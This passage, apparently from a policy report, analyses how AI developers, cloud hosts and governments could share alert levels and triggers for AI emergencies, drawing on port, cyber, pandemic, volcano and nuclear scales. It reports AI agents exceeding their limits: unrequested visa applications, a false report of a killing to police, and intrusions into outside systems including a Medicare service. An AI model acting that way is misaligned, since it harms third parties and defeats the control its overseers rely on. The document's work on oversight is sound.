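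The port rule also depends on measures that accumulate. Each level adds precautions to the one below, so a ship at the higher level has already taken nearly all those required at the lower one. In the invented case of the three Level 3s, neither the developer's measure nor the host's includes the other, so "take the higher level" would not settle what to do.

### A host that serves several states

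Suppose a cloud provider has data centers in France, Japan and the United States, and each government sets an AI alert level from 1 to 3 with cumulative measures. The most direct way to copy the port rule would be to apply each country's level to the machines on its territory. If Japan declared level 3 while the others stayed at 1, the provider would tighten controls only in its Japanese data centers. A customer would have to accept Japan's level before moving a model there, as a ship must accept a port's level before entering.

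The host could probably manage this, since cloud companies already let customers choose the region where their machines run. But a ship is in one port at a time, while a model can run in all three countries at once and serve people in a fourth, which is harder to handle. An agent on a French machine at level 1 could attack a company in Japan. Applying Japan's level to every machine that can reach Japan would close that gap, but then one government's false alarm would restrict the service almost everywhere.

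As a middle course, the host could attach the level to the activity, applying Japan's measures to machines in Japan and to requests from Japanese users, and treating traffic from elsewhere toward Japanese networks more cautiously. This would need better filtering than a territorial rule would, and the host might not know where a customer's users are if the customer passes on their requests.

Three features of the port code would be worth copying even if the level rule proved unworkable. The first is the approved plan, which means a crew doesn't have to devise level 2 measures when they are needed. A developer and a host could agree on the measures for each level when they sign their contract, including which logs must be preserved. The second is the declaration on arrival. A customer could tell the host the developer's current level for a model when it starts running the model, and again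 whenever that level changes. Twenty-four hours' notice would be pointless for software that can start in seconds, but a standing duty to update would serve the same purpose.

The third is the silent alarm. The code requires ships to carry a system that alerts authorities ashore without raising an alarm on board or alerting other ships, because hijackers may be listening. A developer and a host need a separate channel when an escaped agent may be reading their messages, and the same precaution would suit it.

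A host would also need something like the discretion of a ship's master. If a government's level required the host to suspend a model that a hospital was using to monitor patients, someone there should be able to delay that one step, put a temporary control in place and tell the government at once.

Enforcement of AI tiers would be weaker than enforcement at sea. A port state can turn away a ship that refuses its security level, which keeps the cargo out too. A government could likewise forbid a cloud provider to run a model in data centers on its territory, but its citizens could often still use the model from a data center abroad, where another government's lower level applies.

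## Three ways to join separate scales

The port rule works because every government that applies the code uses the same three levels. AI developers, cloud providers and states each have their own scales, so they need to connect them before they can tell whose level is higher. They could publish a translation table, agree on common triggers while letting each party choose its own measures, or replace their separate scales with a single one. Governments have tried all three approaches, for cyberattacks, for travel during the COVID-19 pandemic and for volcanoes.

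### The arithmetic of a translation table

Suppose a developer, a host and a state agency all grade incidents by the same severity score, from 0 to 100. The developer moves up a level at 30, 60 and 85, the host at 50 and 80, and the state at 40, 70 and 90. Real AI scales don't share a score, so translating between them is harder than in this example.

The developer's Level 3 covers scores from 60 to 84. On the host's scale, those scores are Level 2 up to 79 and Level 3 above that. On the state's scale, they are Level 2 up to 69 and Level 3 above that. If the host or the state is told only "developer Level 3", it can't tell whether that means Level 2 or Level 3 on its own scale. A conversion table can't resolve this, because the label doesn't include the score. Of the developer's four levels, only Level 1 has a single equivalent on both of the other scales.

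A common scale would need a boundary wherever any of the three scales has one to preserve every distinction they make. There are eight such boundaries, so the common scale would have nine bands.

| Score | Developer | Host | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30–39 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 40–49 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50–59 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 60–69 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 70–79 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 80–84 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
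| 85–89 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 90–100 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

A cautious host might always round up, but the errors grow when a message passes through several organizations. For example, a developer declares Level 3 for an incident that scores 62, and the host rounds up to its own Level 3, which covers scores from 80 to 100. The host then tells the state, which rounds up again to Level 4, its highest. If the developer had sent the score, the state would have gone to Level 2.

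The number of tables also grows quickly. Twelve organizations that translate directly between one another need a table for each pair, or 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66. If each translates to a single reference scale, they need 12. When one organization revises its scale, the change affects 11 of the 66 pairwise tables but only one of the 12 reference tables. Anthropic changed the definition of a threshold in at least three of the policy versions it issued in 2026. With eleven partners, three such changes would have meant 33 revisions to pairwise tables, compared with three to a reference table.

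However, every message now goes through two translations and can lose information in each. A finer reference scale would reduce the loss. But if twelve four-level scales all put their boundaries in different places, the reference scale would need 37 bands to preserve them all, which is too many for an engineer to use in the middle of the night.

### France's scale beside the American one

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include the United States, Canada and most of Europe and Central Asia, has worked since 2022 on how governments grade cyber incidents. Its handbook for governments, *National Cyber Incident Classification* (2025), reports that 35 of the OSCE's 57 states have or plan a national classification system, and 23 of those 35 are in the European Union.

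The handbook reproduces a French table that matches France's levels to the American ones. Levels 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5 match one to one, but France divides Level 1 into 1A, a "significant event" with low impact, and 1B, an "incident" with medium but contained impact. Both correspond to the American Level 1, so French officials can always convert their level to an American one, but they have to work out whether an American Level 1 is a 1A or a 1B. The American system also divides baseline incidents into blue for minor and white for negligible, and the French table lists only white.

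Matching levels can still have different meanings. At Levels 4 and 5, France considers case by case whether an incident might amount to an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers self-defense. It thinks an incident at a lower level probably can't. The American weighted score, as the handbook describes it, involves no such legal judgment. An American "Level 4" translated correctly into French would therefore raise a question about the use of force that the sender may not have intended.

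France's table works as well as it does mainly because France's scale resembles the American one, which is two years older. OSCE notes that France designed its scale partly to support international cooperation. Britain numbers its scale in the opposite direction, with category 1 of six as a national emergency, according to OSCE. AI developers' scales show little sign of being designed for cooperation, so their tables would have more split levels than France's.

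The states surveyed for OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification*, the 2022 study behind the handbook, mostly wanted something more modest than a common scale. Most agreed that they could start by telling one another how their national systems work. OSCE notes that taking part in dedicated exchanges and exercises is harder, especially for smaller countries with few staff. The handbook warns that outsiders may over- or underestimate an incident if they see its published level without knowing how officials arrived at it, and it advises governments to publish definitions and context with the level. A developer could do the same with almost no extra work.

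The handbook presents the French table only as an example, so it is not evidence that the table has helped anyone during an attack.

### One trigger, each country's own rules

In September 2020, European countries were each using their own criteria to restrict travel from places with many COVID-19 cases. The European Commission wanted a single green, orange and red system, "not a kaleidoscope of individual measures", according to an announcement republished by Wired-Gov.

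The member states agreed on the colors in October. The Council of the EU's *COVID-19* (2020) sets out the criteria, which combine new cases over 14 days with the share of tests that were positive in the last week.

| Share of tests positive | Under 25 cases per 100,000 people | 25 to 49 | 50 to 150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | Green | Orange | Orange | Red |
| 4% or more | Orange | Orange | Red | Red |

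A region was gray if it reported too little information or carried out fewer than 300 tests per 100,000 people. Without that rule, a region could have turned green by not testing. An AI scale would need a gray tier too, because a developer that barely monitors its agents will report few escapes. American volcanologists similarly list a volcano without instruments as "non-assigned" rather than green.

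The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, drew the map and published it every Thursday from data that governments had reported by the end of Tuesday. Countries outside the EU could also share the map, and the legal text on EUR-Lex (2021) includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, with Switzerland to follow.

Governments agreed not to restrict travel to or from green areas and, in principle, not to refuse entry to travelers from other member states, but each still chose its own measures for the other colors. Wired-Gov's *COVID-19*, a copy of the Council's announcement, lists options including quarantine, a form recording where a traveler would be staying, and a test, which a country could let people take before they left home. Two people leaving the same red region could therefore face quarantine in one country and paperwork in another, even if both countries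 followed the recommendation. An EU explanation of the map, kept by the Dutch document service 1848, says only that travelers from orange or red regions "can expect" restrictions. They had to look up each country's rules, for example on the Re-open EU website.

So the map showed which regions were red, but not what that would mean for a traveler. In a later proposal, published by the Austrian Parliament, the Commission still warned that divergence between countries hurt the economy and might undermine public trust in health measures.

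Different measures would do less harm between a developer, a host and a state agency than they did between France and Spain. A developer and a host do different jobs, so their measures should differ, whereas border officials in two countries do the same job and a traveler can fairly ask why their rules don't match. Suppose the developer, host and state agency agree on one trigger, that an agent has entered an outside system without instruction and the developer can't account for every running copy. The developer would stop the runs, the host would cut outbound traffic but keep the machines on, and the state would warn likely victims, all without converting tiers between scales. Two hosts that sell the same model are more like the two countries, though, so they would need to agree on measures as well as the trigger.

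The map would have been much too slow for an escaped AI agent. Suppose a region's daily cases jump from 1 to 15 per 100,000 people, while the share of tests that are positive stays under 4%. The 14-day total would take ten days to pass 150 and turn the region red, and it could take up to eight more days for the next map to come out. A common trigger for AI emergencies would have to be based on single events rather than totals, and on reports that arrive within minutes.

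A shared trigger is easier to revise than 66 tables, but a revision affects everyone at once. In June 2021, the EU raised its thresholds, according to WB6 CIF (2021), a forum of chambers of commerce in the Western Balkans. A region with 40 cases and 3% positive tests would have been orange under the old thresholds and green under the new ones. One with 160 cases and the same share of positive tests would have gone from red to orange. If a government had written "red" into its own rules, the revision would have changed their effect without the government amending them. Under the revision, governments were also supposed to consider vaccination and new variants of the virus, so the color alone no longer covered everything they had to weigh.

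### One alert scale for five volcano observatories

The US Geological Survey runs volcano observatories in Alaska, Hawaii, the Cascade Range, Yellowstone and Long Valley in California. By the early 2000s, three of them had their own alert scales. Yellowstone wanted one but couldn't decide which to copy, and Hawaii didn't want one. Since 2006, all five have used a common system. *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) attributes the change to the need for clear warnings during volcanic crises.

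Fearnley (2011), in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, found from interviews and internal emails that the process was long. Emergency managers near two Cascade volcanoes asked for the words that the National Weather Service uses for floods, so that they would have only one set to teach. The government also pushed for standard warnings after the September 11 attacks. Airlines, which helped to fund the Alaskan observatory, wanted the color code that the observatory had devised for volcanic ash.

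A committee proposed a single scale in May 2004. That October, Mount St. Helens began to erupt before management had signed the proposal, and the Cascades observatory kept its old scale because it didn't want to change its warnings in the middle of a crisis. After three years of talks, the agency ended up with two scales, one for people on the ground (Normal, Advisory, Watch, Warning) and one for pilots (Green, Yellow, Orange, Red). The scales usually move together but can differ at the top two levels, so lava that threatens a town but produces little ash can be a Warning for the town and Orange for aircraft.

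Local differences returned as soon as the observatories began to use the system:

- Kilauea, in Hawaii, was erupting almost continuously and so stayed at Watch and Orange, even when it gave off negligible ash. Local agencies learned nothing from a level that never changed.
- Alaska's observatory had never separated the two scales when Fearnley studied it, although its eruptions often threaten aircraft and hardly anyone on the ground. Some of its scientists worried that a person might be fishing or camping near the volcano.
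- Hawaiian scientists argued about what color to give another volcano, Mauna Loa. Those who had used alert levels elsewhere wanted to leave room to go higher later, while others applied the written definition strictly.

Watch and Orange also have two official meanings, either that an eruption has become more likely or that a minor one is already under way. A fifth level would have separated the two meanings, but the Weather Service had no fifth word, and the committee did not want its scale to resemble the government's five-color terrorism scale, which staff considered ineffective.

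Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, describe a pilot used to flying in Alaska, where Orange had meant a risk of ash. On a flight to Hawaii he saw that Kilauea was at Orange and expected a diversion or an ash advisory, but he received neither and landed normally. Kilauea was erupting, but its plume was so small that it restricted only low flying nearby. The pilot knew the scale and the observatory had applied it correctly, but he expected Orange to mean what it usually meant in Alaska.

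Even one volcano can need several alert levels at once. When Pichincha erupted in Ecuador in 1999, a USGS team helping there faced what it rated as a moderate danger to aircraft (Orange), a severe danger to towns 10 to 20 kilometers from the summit (Red), and a light dusting of ash on Quito (Yellow). The American scale avoids this problem by describing the volcano rather than the danger to any particular person, so people have to work out their own danger from it.

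Standardization did help when observatories sent staff to one another in a crisis, because visitors no longer had to learn a new scale. The Cascades and Long Valley observatories, whose old scales were similar, had few complaints. But much of the warning work happens outside the scale. When a level changes, staff telephone the main agencies in a set order and explain why before sending the written notice. Many of the people Fearnley and Beaven interviewed saw the level as a signal for busy people to pick up the phone.

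These findings come from 93 interviews between 2007 and 2009, when the system was new, so some of the trouble may have been temporary. The interviews recorded what scientists and officials thought of the scale and can't show whether people were safer under it. But they show that five offices of a single agency found it hard to agree on one scale, even though they had a common management that could order the change, and developers and hosts have no such management.

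The aviation code went much further, and the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it worldwide in 2005. Fearnley attributes the difference to the users. Airlines face a single hazard, ash, and have similar sophisticated equipment, while people on the ground face lava, mudflows, gas and more, for which no worldwide scale exists. The code nearly failed at the start, when specialists at a 1990 staff meeting in Anchorage expanded the first draft into a six-by-six grid before returning to four colors. An AI equivalent would be a short scale for one hazard that every party recognizes, such as stolen model weights, rather than a single scale for everything from stolen weights to psychological harm.

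### If the highest level binds everyone

Even with a common scale, or a good enough table for converting between scales, the parties need a rule for when they declare different levels. The port rule applies the higher of two levels. With twelve organizations, the same rule would let any one of them raise the level for all.

Suppose twelve organizations use the highest-level rule, so that an emergency declared by any one of them binds them all. If each has a 2% chance of declaring a false emergency in any month, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all twelve avoid a false alarm that month is 0.98¹², or about 78.5%. In the other 21.5% of months, at least one false alarm binds all twelve. That happens two or three times a year, compared with about once every four years for an organization acting alone.

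Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false alarms but delays the response to real emergencies. Suppose that in a real emergency each organization takes six hours on average to become convinced, and that the times vary at random, following an exponential distribution (many are short and a few are very long). The first of the twelve organizations would be convinced after half an hour on average, and the last after almost 19 hours. Rules that require more than one organization to be convinced, but not all twelve, do surprisingly well.

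| Organizations that must agree | Months with a false alarm | Average wait in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 21.5% | 30 minutes |
| Any two | 2.3% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Any three | 0.15% | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| All twelve | Practically none | 18 hours 37 minutes |

Waiting for a second organization takes about 33 minutes and removes roughly nine in ten of the false alarms. With one real emergency a year, the highest-level rule would be worth having only if those 33 minutes mattered more than two extra stoppages. They might if an agent were copying itself across the internet, but they wouldn't for most incidents.

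The table assumes the twelve have separate evidence. If they all rely on the same detector, two can be wrong as easily as one, and a second declaration adds nothing. A harder problem is that often only one party can see the emergency. When a developer finds that someone has stolen its model's weights, no host or government can confirm the theft until the developer shares what it knows, so requiring two declarations could delay the response indefinitely.

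Splitting the measures into two groups would help with both. One organization's declaration could bind everyone to steps that take little effort, such as saving logs and putting staff on call, while suspending accounts or withdrawing a model would need a second organization's declaration. The first organization would have to send its evidence along with its emergency level so that the others could judge it.

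Incentives further complicate the highest-level rule. An organization might declare an emergency too readily if doing so would stop its rivals' work, or keep quiet for fear of angering its customers. Frequent alarms also wear people out. Alaskan officials told Fearnley and Beaven that when a volcano stays at one raised alert level for long, the people watching it come to see that as normal and may be unprepared if it erupts suddenly.

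### The case for leaving the scales alone

The experience in Hawaii is the best argument for local scales. A level is useful if it changes when local people need to act, and levels defined for explosive volcanoes in Alaska did not do that at Kilauea. Fearnley concludes that agencies should put less effort into refining a standard scale and more into communication between scientists and users. Volcanologists have also rejected a worldwide scale for hazards on the ground. A cloud provider might similarly object that a developer's scale grades what a model can do and doesn't help with a customer whose machines are sending strange traffic.

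The need to suit local conditions is a much better argument for local measures and additions than for keeping every trigger separate. Several volcano observatories run extra alert systems for gas, mudflows or hot springs alongside the national one. A cloud provider could likewise keep its own levels for ordinary abuse and use a common trigger only for escaped agents and stolen weights.

The other argument for separate scales is that they preserve independent judgment. If three organizations each miss a certain danger one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. If they all adopt a single organization's grade, they will all miss it one time in ten. Separate scales can also reveal useful disagreements. An official who noticed that the same model could be Critical at OpenAI and only CB-1 at Anthropic could ask both companies why.

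But judgments are independent when separate people look at separate evidence, and they can do that with the same scale. A common scale also makes disagreements easier to find. With the invented scales above, a developer at Level 3 and a host at Level 2 may agree completely about an incident that scores 65, or the host may have missed something. If both used one scale, different levels would mean that one of them was wrong, and they could find out which.

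A shared definition can still cause everyone to miss the same danger. New York, for example, dropped its trigger for escapes that hurt nobody when it aligned its law with California's. The European color map had a similar effect in green areas, where governments agreed not to impose their own restrictions. An agreed AI trigger would be safer as a minimum, like the port's level for a visiting ship. A state or host that saw danger earlier could then still act under its own scale.

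## Who could own a shared AI scale

Even a scale that sets only a minimum needs an owner to write the definitions, revise them as models change and settle disputes about what they mean. The owner doesn't have to declare levels or make anyone respond to them.

Five questions help compare the possible owners. Do developers, hosts and governments accept the owner's authority? Does that authority cover hosts as well as developers? How fast can the owner revise a definition? Would competing companies tell it bad news? Would it define levels, declare them or compel a response? No existing body does well on all five, but the owners of three older scales managed without some of these strengths.

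### The nuclear scale: one manual, national ratings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990, drawing on scales that France and Japan already used. The IAEA maintains the manual, but national officials rate events and should report any at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

After the Fukushima accident began on March 11, 2011, Japan's regulator first rated it level 4. Within days the French regulator said publicly that it was level 6. Japan raised its rating to 5 on March 18 and to 7, the maximum, on April 12. The French could contradict the Japanese rating because both countries used the same manual. If a company grades its own incident on an unpublished scale, as OpenAI does, outsiders can't contradict it in the same way.

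The INES rating for the Fukushima accident took a month to settle, but the delay did less harm than it could have because no emergency measures depended on the rating. Japan ordered the first evacuations on the night of March 11, 2011, before anyone had rated the accident. The IAEA advises countries not to use INES to run an emergency response, and American nuclear plants use a separate four-step emergency classification for that purpose. INES is therefore a good model for rating the severity of AI incidents but a poor one for setting alert levels.

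### Traffic lights for secrets

The Traffic Light Protocol uses colors to show how widely a recipient may share information. A British government center for infrastructure security devised it in the early 2000s. Other organizations adopted it with their own definitions, so "amber" could allow sharing only with staff at one organization and with both staff and clients at another.

FIRST, an association of incident-response teams from companies, governments and universities, published a standard version of the Traffic Light Protocol in 2016. In 2022 it renamed the "white" label "clear" and added "amber+strict", which limits sharing to the recipient's organization. CISA switched to the new version that November, although FIRST has no authority over any government.

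Agencies could accept FIRST's wording easily because adopting a color doesn't oblige anyone to stop work. A tier that requires suspending a paying customer would meet more resistance. Developers could still use the protocol as it stands. "Red" limits information to the individuals who receive it, so a developer could send a red warning to a host's security staff without it being shared with the host's model-building staff.

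### WHO: a declaration without a common response

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing a possible international emergency. WHO's director-general then decides, with advice from a committee of outside experts, whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The resulting recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them.

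WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on January 30, 2020, a week after its emergency committee split over whether to advise it. The committee could only answer yes or no, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. Member states added a tier in June 2024, but they put it above the existing one. The new tier, called a "pandemic emergency", is for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The change took effect in September 2025 for countries that hadn't rejected it, which excluded the United States because it had rejected the change that July.

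In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) present the COVID-19 pandemic as a warning. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures while China imposed strict quarantines, and WHO had no means of coordinating these responses. WHO had a single trigger and an official with the authority to declare it, but governments had not agreed on even a minimum response, which they could have done without adopting identical measures.

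### The candidates side by side

| Candidate | Who accepts its authority | Does it reach hosts? | Time to revise | Would it hear bad news? | Likely power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its six members | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Months | Yes, on three agreed subjects | Define |
| NIST, CISA and the NSA | US companies, voluntarily | Yes, as advice | Months to years | Some, voluntarily | Define |
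| Super Intelligence Force (White House task force) | US companies, under political pressure | Unclear | Weeks | Some, from companies that fear worse | Declare |
| European AI Office | Developers that offer models in the EU | Only if they also provide models | About a year for the code, longer for the act | Yes, by law | Define and compel |
| OECD | Its members and partner countries | Anyone may report | About two years | Little, since it relies on news reports | Define |
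| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, including those of the US and China | Yes, through certification | About three years | No | Define |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member governments | Not directly | Depends on the members | Some, through model tests | Advise on declaring |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | No | Depends on relations | Only what each government knows | Notify |

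### Companies that already share warnings

Of the candidates, the Frontier Model Forum has the most practice at passing confidential warnings between rivals. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to models and "capabilities of concern". Recipients may use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies but gives no figures.

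An escaped agent fits awkwardly into that agreement because the "threats" it covers are attacks on AI models rather than attacks by them. Members may use shared information to plan for incidents, but that is different from running a live alert. The only members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which leaves out xAI, the Chinese developers, and hosts that don't build frontier models.

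The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it has a serious argument for keeping its information sharing separate. If telling a competitor about a weakness creates a duty to tell a regulator, companies will tell their competitors less. A shared scale would have a similar problem. If a state required a report for every event at Level 3 of a Forum scale, members would have a reason to rate an event as Level 2 instead, and to define Level 3 narrowly when writing the scale.

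The Forum also thinks that near misses and warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels, because too many mandatory reports could hide the important ones. That is reasonable for most anomalies, but OpenAI's alert of June 27 would probably have counted as a warning sign.

The White House accord offers a looser industry arrangement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the single page that six companies signed on September 29. They agreed to have:

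- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and that prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

None of these commitments involves a severity level or a duty to warn a host. But the companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", and a severity scale could be one of them. NDTV Profit's report of the signing lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Unlike a scale from the Forum, one from this group would cover xAI, but it would start without Amazon and Microsoft.

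Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common definition of an escape is much easier to defend than an agreement among competitors to stop selling at Level 4. A company worried about lawsuits could therefore accept common labels and triggers but refuse common measures.

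### Washington's agencies and its task force

NIST, CISA and the NSA are the natural American authors of a shared scale because their October practices already define a control incident. But they left severity scoring for later, and their guidance is voluntary.

The Super Intelligence Force has more political weight. President Trump announced it on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report, until about February 1, 2027. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The heads of NIST and CISA are not among them, so the people closest to writing a scale work separately from those closest to enforcing one.

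Clayton has called incident reporting by companies, and the response by government and industry, a central priority. He cited incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A State Department official counted 19 applications in August and one in May, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them, and the agents did not compromise its systems.

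RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report, adds that an agent falsely reported a killing to Philadelphia police. It also says Anthropic discovered the incidents at the end of September, at least four months after the first visa application.

The Force responded that notifying victims and repairing the damage "is not optional" and is a critical national security duty. It said it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs, and that it expected companies to compensate victims and cooperate with law enforcement. RMF24 notes that the statement names no penalties. UA.News calls it a requirement in its headline but finds no mechanism for checking compliance. The demand appears not to be legally binding, since Clayton was still discussing whether to make reporting mandatory.

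Twenty unprocessed visa forms would rank near the bottom of almost any severity scale. The Force still treated them as a national security matter, perhaps because the target was a government department or because it wanted to set an example. Either reason could make sense politically, but if the Force declared levels this way, companies could not use a scale to predict its response.

### Definitions that cross borders

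The European AI Office can enforce its requests by fining providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives companies a reason to report bad news, and American developers that sell in Europe already have to answer to the Office. But the duties it enforces fall on model providers, so a company that only rents out computers is mostly outside its reach. Its definitions also reflect the politics of a European law that other countries never adopted.

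The OECD has less power but a better claim to neutrality. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items for an incident report. It starts with 88 items from four existing systems, keeps the 10 that appear in at least three of them, and adds 19 to fill gaps. Officials from the European Commission, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute helped to chair the group that oversaw the work, so both the EU and the US were involved from the start, but China is not an OECD member.

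Seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system was involved, who is reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The name of the system and the company behind it are optional. This suits a database that accepts reports from anyone, including a victim who can't tell whose agent broke in, as Hugging Face couldn't in July. The mandatory items alone would not be enough for an alert, because a host needs to know which customer's machines to check.

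The form's severity options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so an escaped agent that hurts nobody gets its own label, which California's law doesn't give it. But the options combine two scales, whether harm has happened and how bad it is or could be. If someone read the list as a single ranking, a stolen model that could help make a biological weapon would be a "serious hazard", one step below an "incident" in which a chatbot's advice made one person slightly ill. The form lets a reporter tick more than one option, which suggests that Perset and colleagues didn't intend a single ranking.

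The OECD's incident monitor gathers its cases from news stories, though Perset and colleagues want to open it to direct submissions. Their framework covers reporting and leaves each country to decide how to respond, so countries and companies could adopt the form quickly. Its designers expect some users to make more items mandatory, so an emergency version could require the system's name, the developer and any steps already taken.

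ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have the widest membership, and both the American and Chinese national standards bodies take part in their AI committee. Cloud companies already pay auditors to certify them against ISO standards, so a severity scale could reach them through a process they know. But an ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, so work that began in January 2027 would finish around 2030. Developers may have revised their own scales many times by then.

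An owner that makes decisions slowly could still manage the parts of a scale that rarely change, such as whether higher numbers mean greater severity and what "pause" means. The list of dangerous capabilities would need to be in an annex that someone else could revise within weeks.

### The safety institutes as a crisis team

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The institutes test models and compare methods, and several have early access to models through agreements with developers. Wilkinson and colleagues think the network is the most workable place for teams of experts who would diagnose an AI emergency and advise governments during it, as WHO's teams do in an outbreak. They recommend formal crisis mandates, more money and staff who work close to political leaders.

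OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June, during internal training and testing. It reports no evidence that the model reached records tied to individual patients. Australia and the United States both belong to the network, so with a shared scale their institutes could have agreed on a grade for the incident, and Australia would have received a technical account from a body that does not sell AI models.

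But the institutes have little power to make developers share information, and they are not always outsiders. The UK institute, which ran one of the summer's tests that went wrong, would sometimes have to grade its own incidents. Wilkinson and colleagues add that politicians would have to decide which national agency outranks the others. In the United States, that dispute would involve NIST, CISA, the NSA and now the Force.

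### The line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, September 25, 2026) noted that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, since the White House replaced "AI" with "SI".

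EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the U.S.-China channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

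Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 doesn't appear to have answered these questions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account promised greater cooperation on AI but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding that humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI. Reuters' account of his interview, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

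Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers, and Washington calls Beijing to say that nobody ordered it. China has no way to verify that, and a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The call would be more believable if it came before China found the intrusion and included the agent's logs, the developer's name and proof that the runs had stopped. But Washington can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, and in July even OpenAI was slow to learn what its agents had done.

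Political disputes can also close such a channel. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it but used it little. Military officials held the first meeting of a new crisis-communication group on November 2 and 3, 2026. If the hotline closed again, a scale that both countries understood would still be useful, because either could publish a level for the other to read. This is a reason for someone else to own the definitions.

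### Building a new body

The IAEA opened in July 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and an AI agency with inspectors would probably take at least as long. FIRST, an association that incident response teams founded in 1990, is a smaller model. It began two years after an early internet worm showed that the teams badly needed to communicate. A similar association of duty staff at AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies could own the scale without a treaty and revise it by a vote of the people who use it.

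For anything more ambitious, Wilkinson and colleagues expect states to act only after a crisis, and recommend preparing the documents beforehand. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limited a class of refrigerant gases. The United States had a draft ready years before enough governments would support it. States drafting an AI equivalent would settle its scope, main duties and vocabulary early, and leave the arguments about enforcement and sovereignty until they needed to sign it. A four-level scale with agreed triggers could be one chapter of such a draft. The closest thing to a text for that chapter is the set of international escalation criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested on ten incidents.

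The Chatham House team studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, and also drew on interviews. They found that a crisis led to lasting rules when the harm fell on all the major powers, capable institutions already existed, people agreed on what had happened, and someone had the authority to act. The four conditions are plausible, but three cases can't show that all of them are necessary, particularly when the researchers knew how each had turned out.

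AI incidents may often fail to meet the shared-harm condition. When one country's model damages another country, the injured government has someone to blame and the other has a reason to play down the event. The summer of 2026 was a mild version of such a crisis. The responses within three months included a voluntary accord, voluntary guidance, a bilateral channel without a threshold and a task force, as governments chose measures they could take alone or in pairs.

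### Emergency powers that are too easy to trigger

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare contingency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies, temporarily restrict their operations and activate international channels. Courts and public scrutiny would limit these powers, because the researchers want to avoid a state of exception outside democratic control.

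Ownership of the scale matters much more when a level automatically triggers legal powers. If Level 4 gives a government the power to restrict a company, whoever can change the definition of Level 4 can change when that power applies. An industry owner could narrow the definition until nothing qualified, and a government owner could widen it to cover a protest organized with a chatbot. Europe's pandemic map carried the same risk when the EU changed its thresholds.

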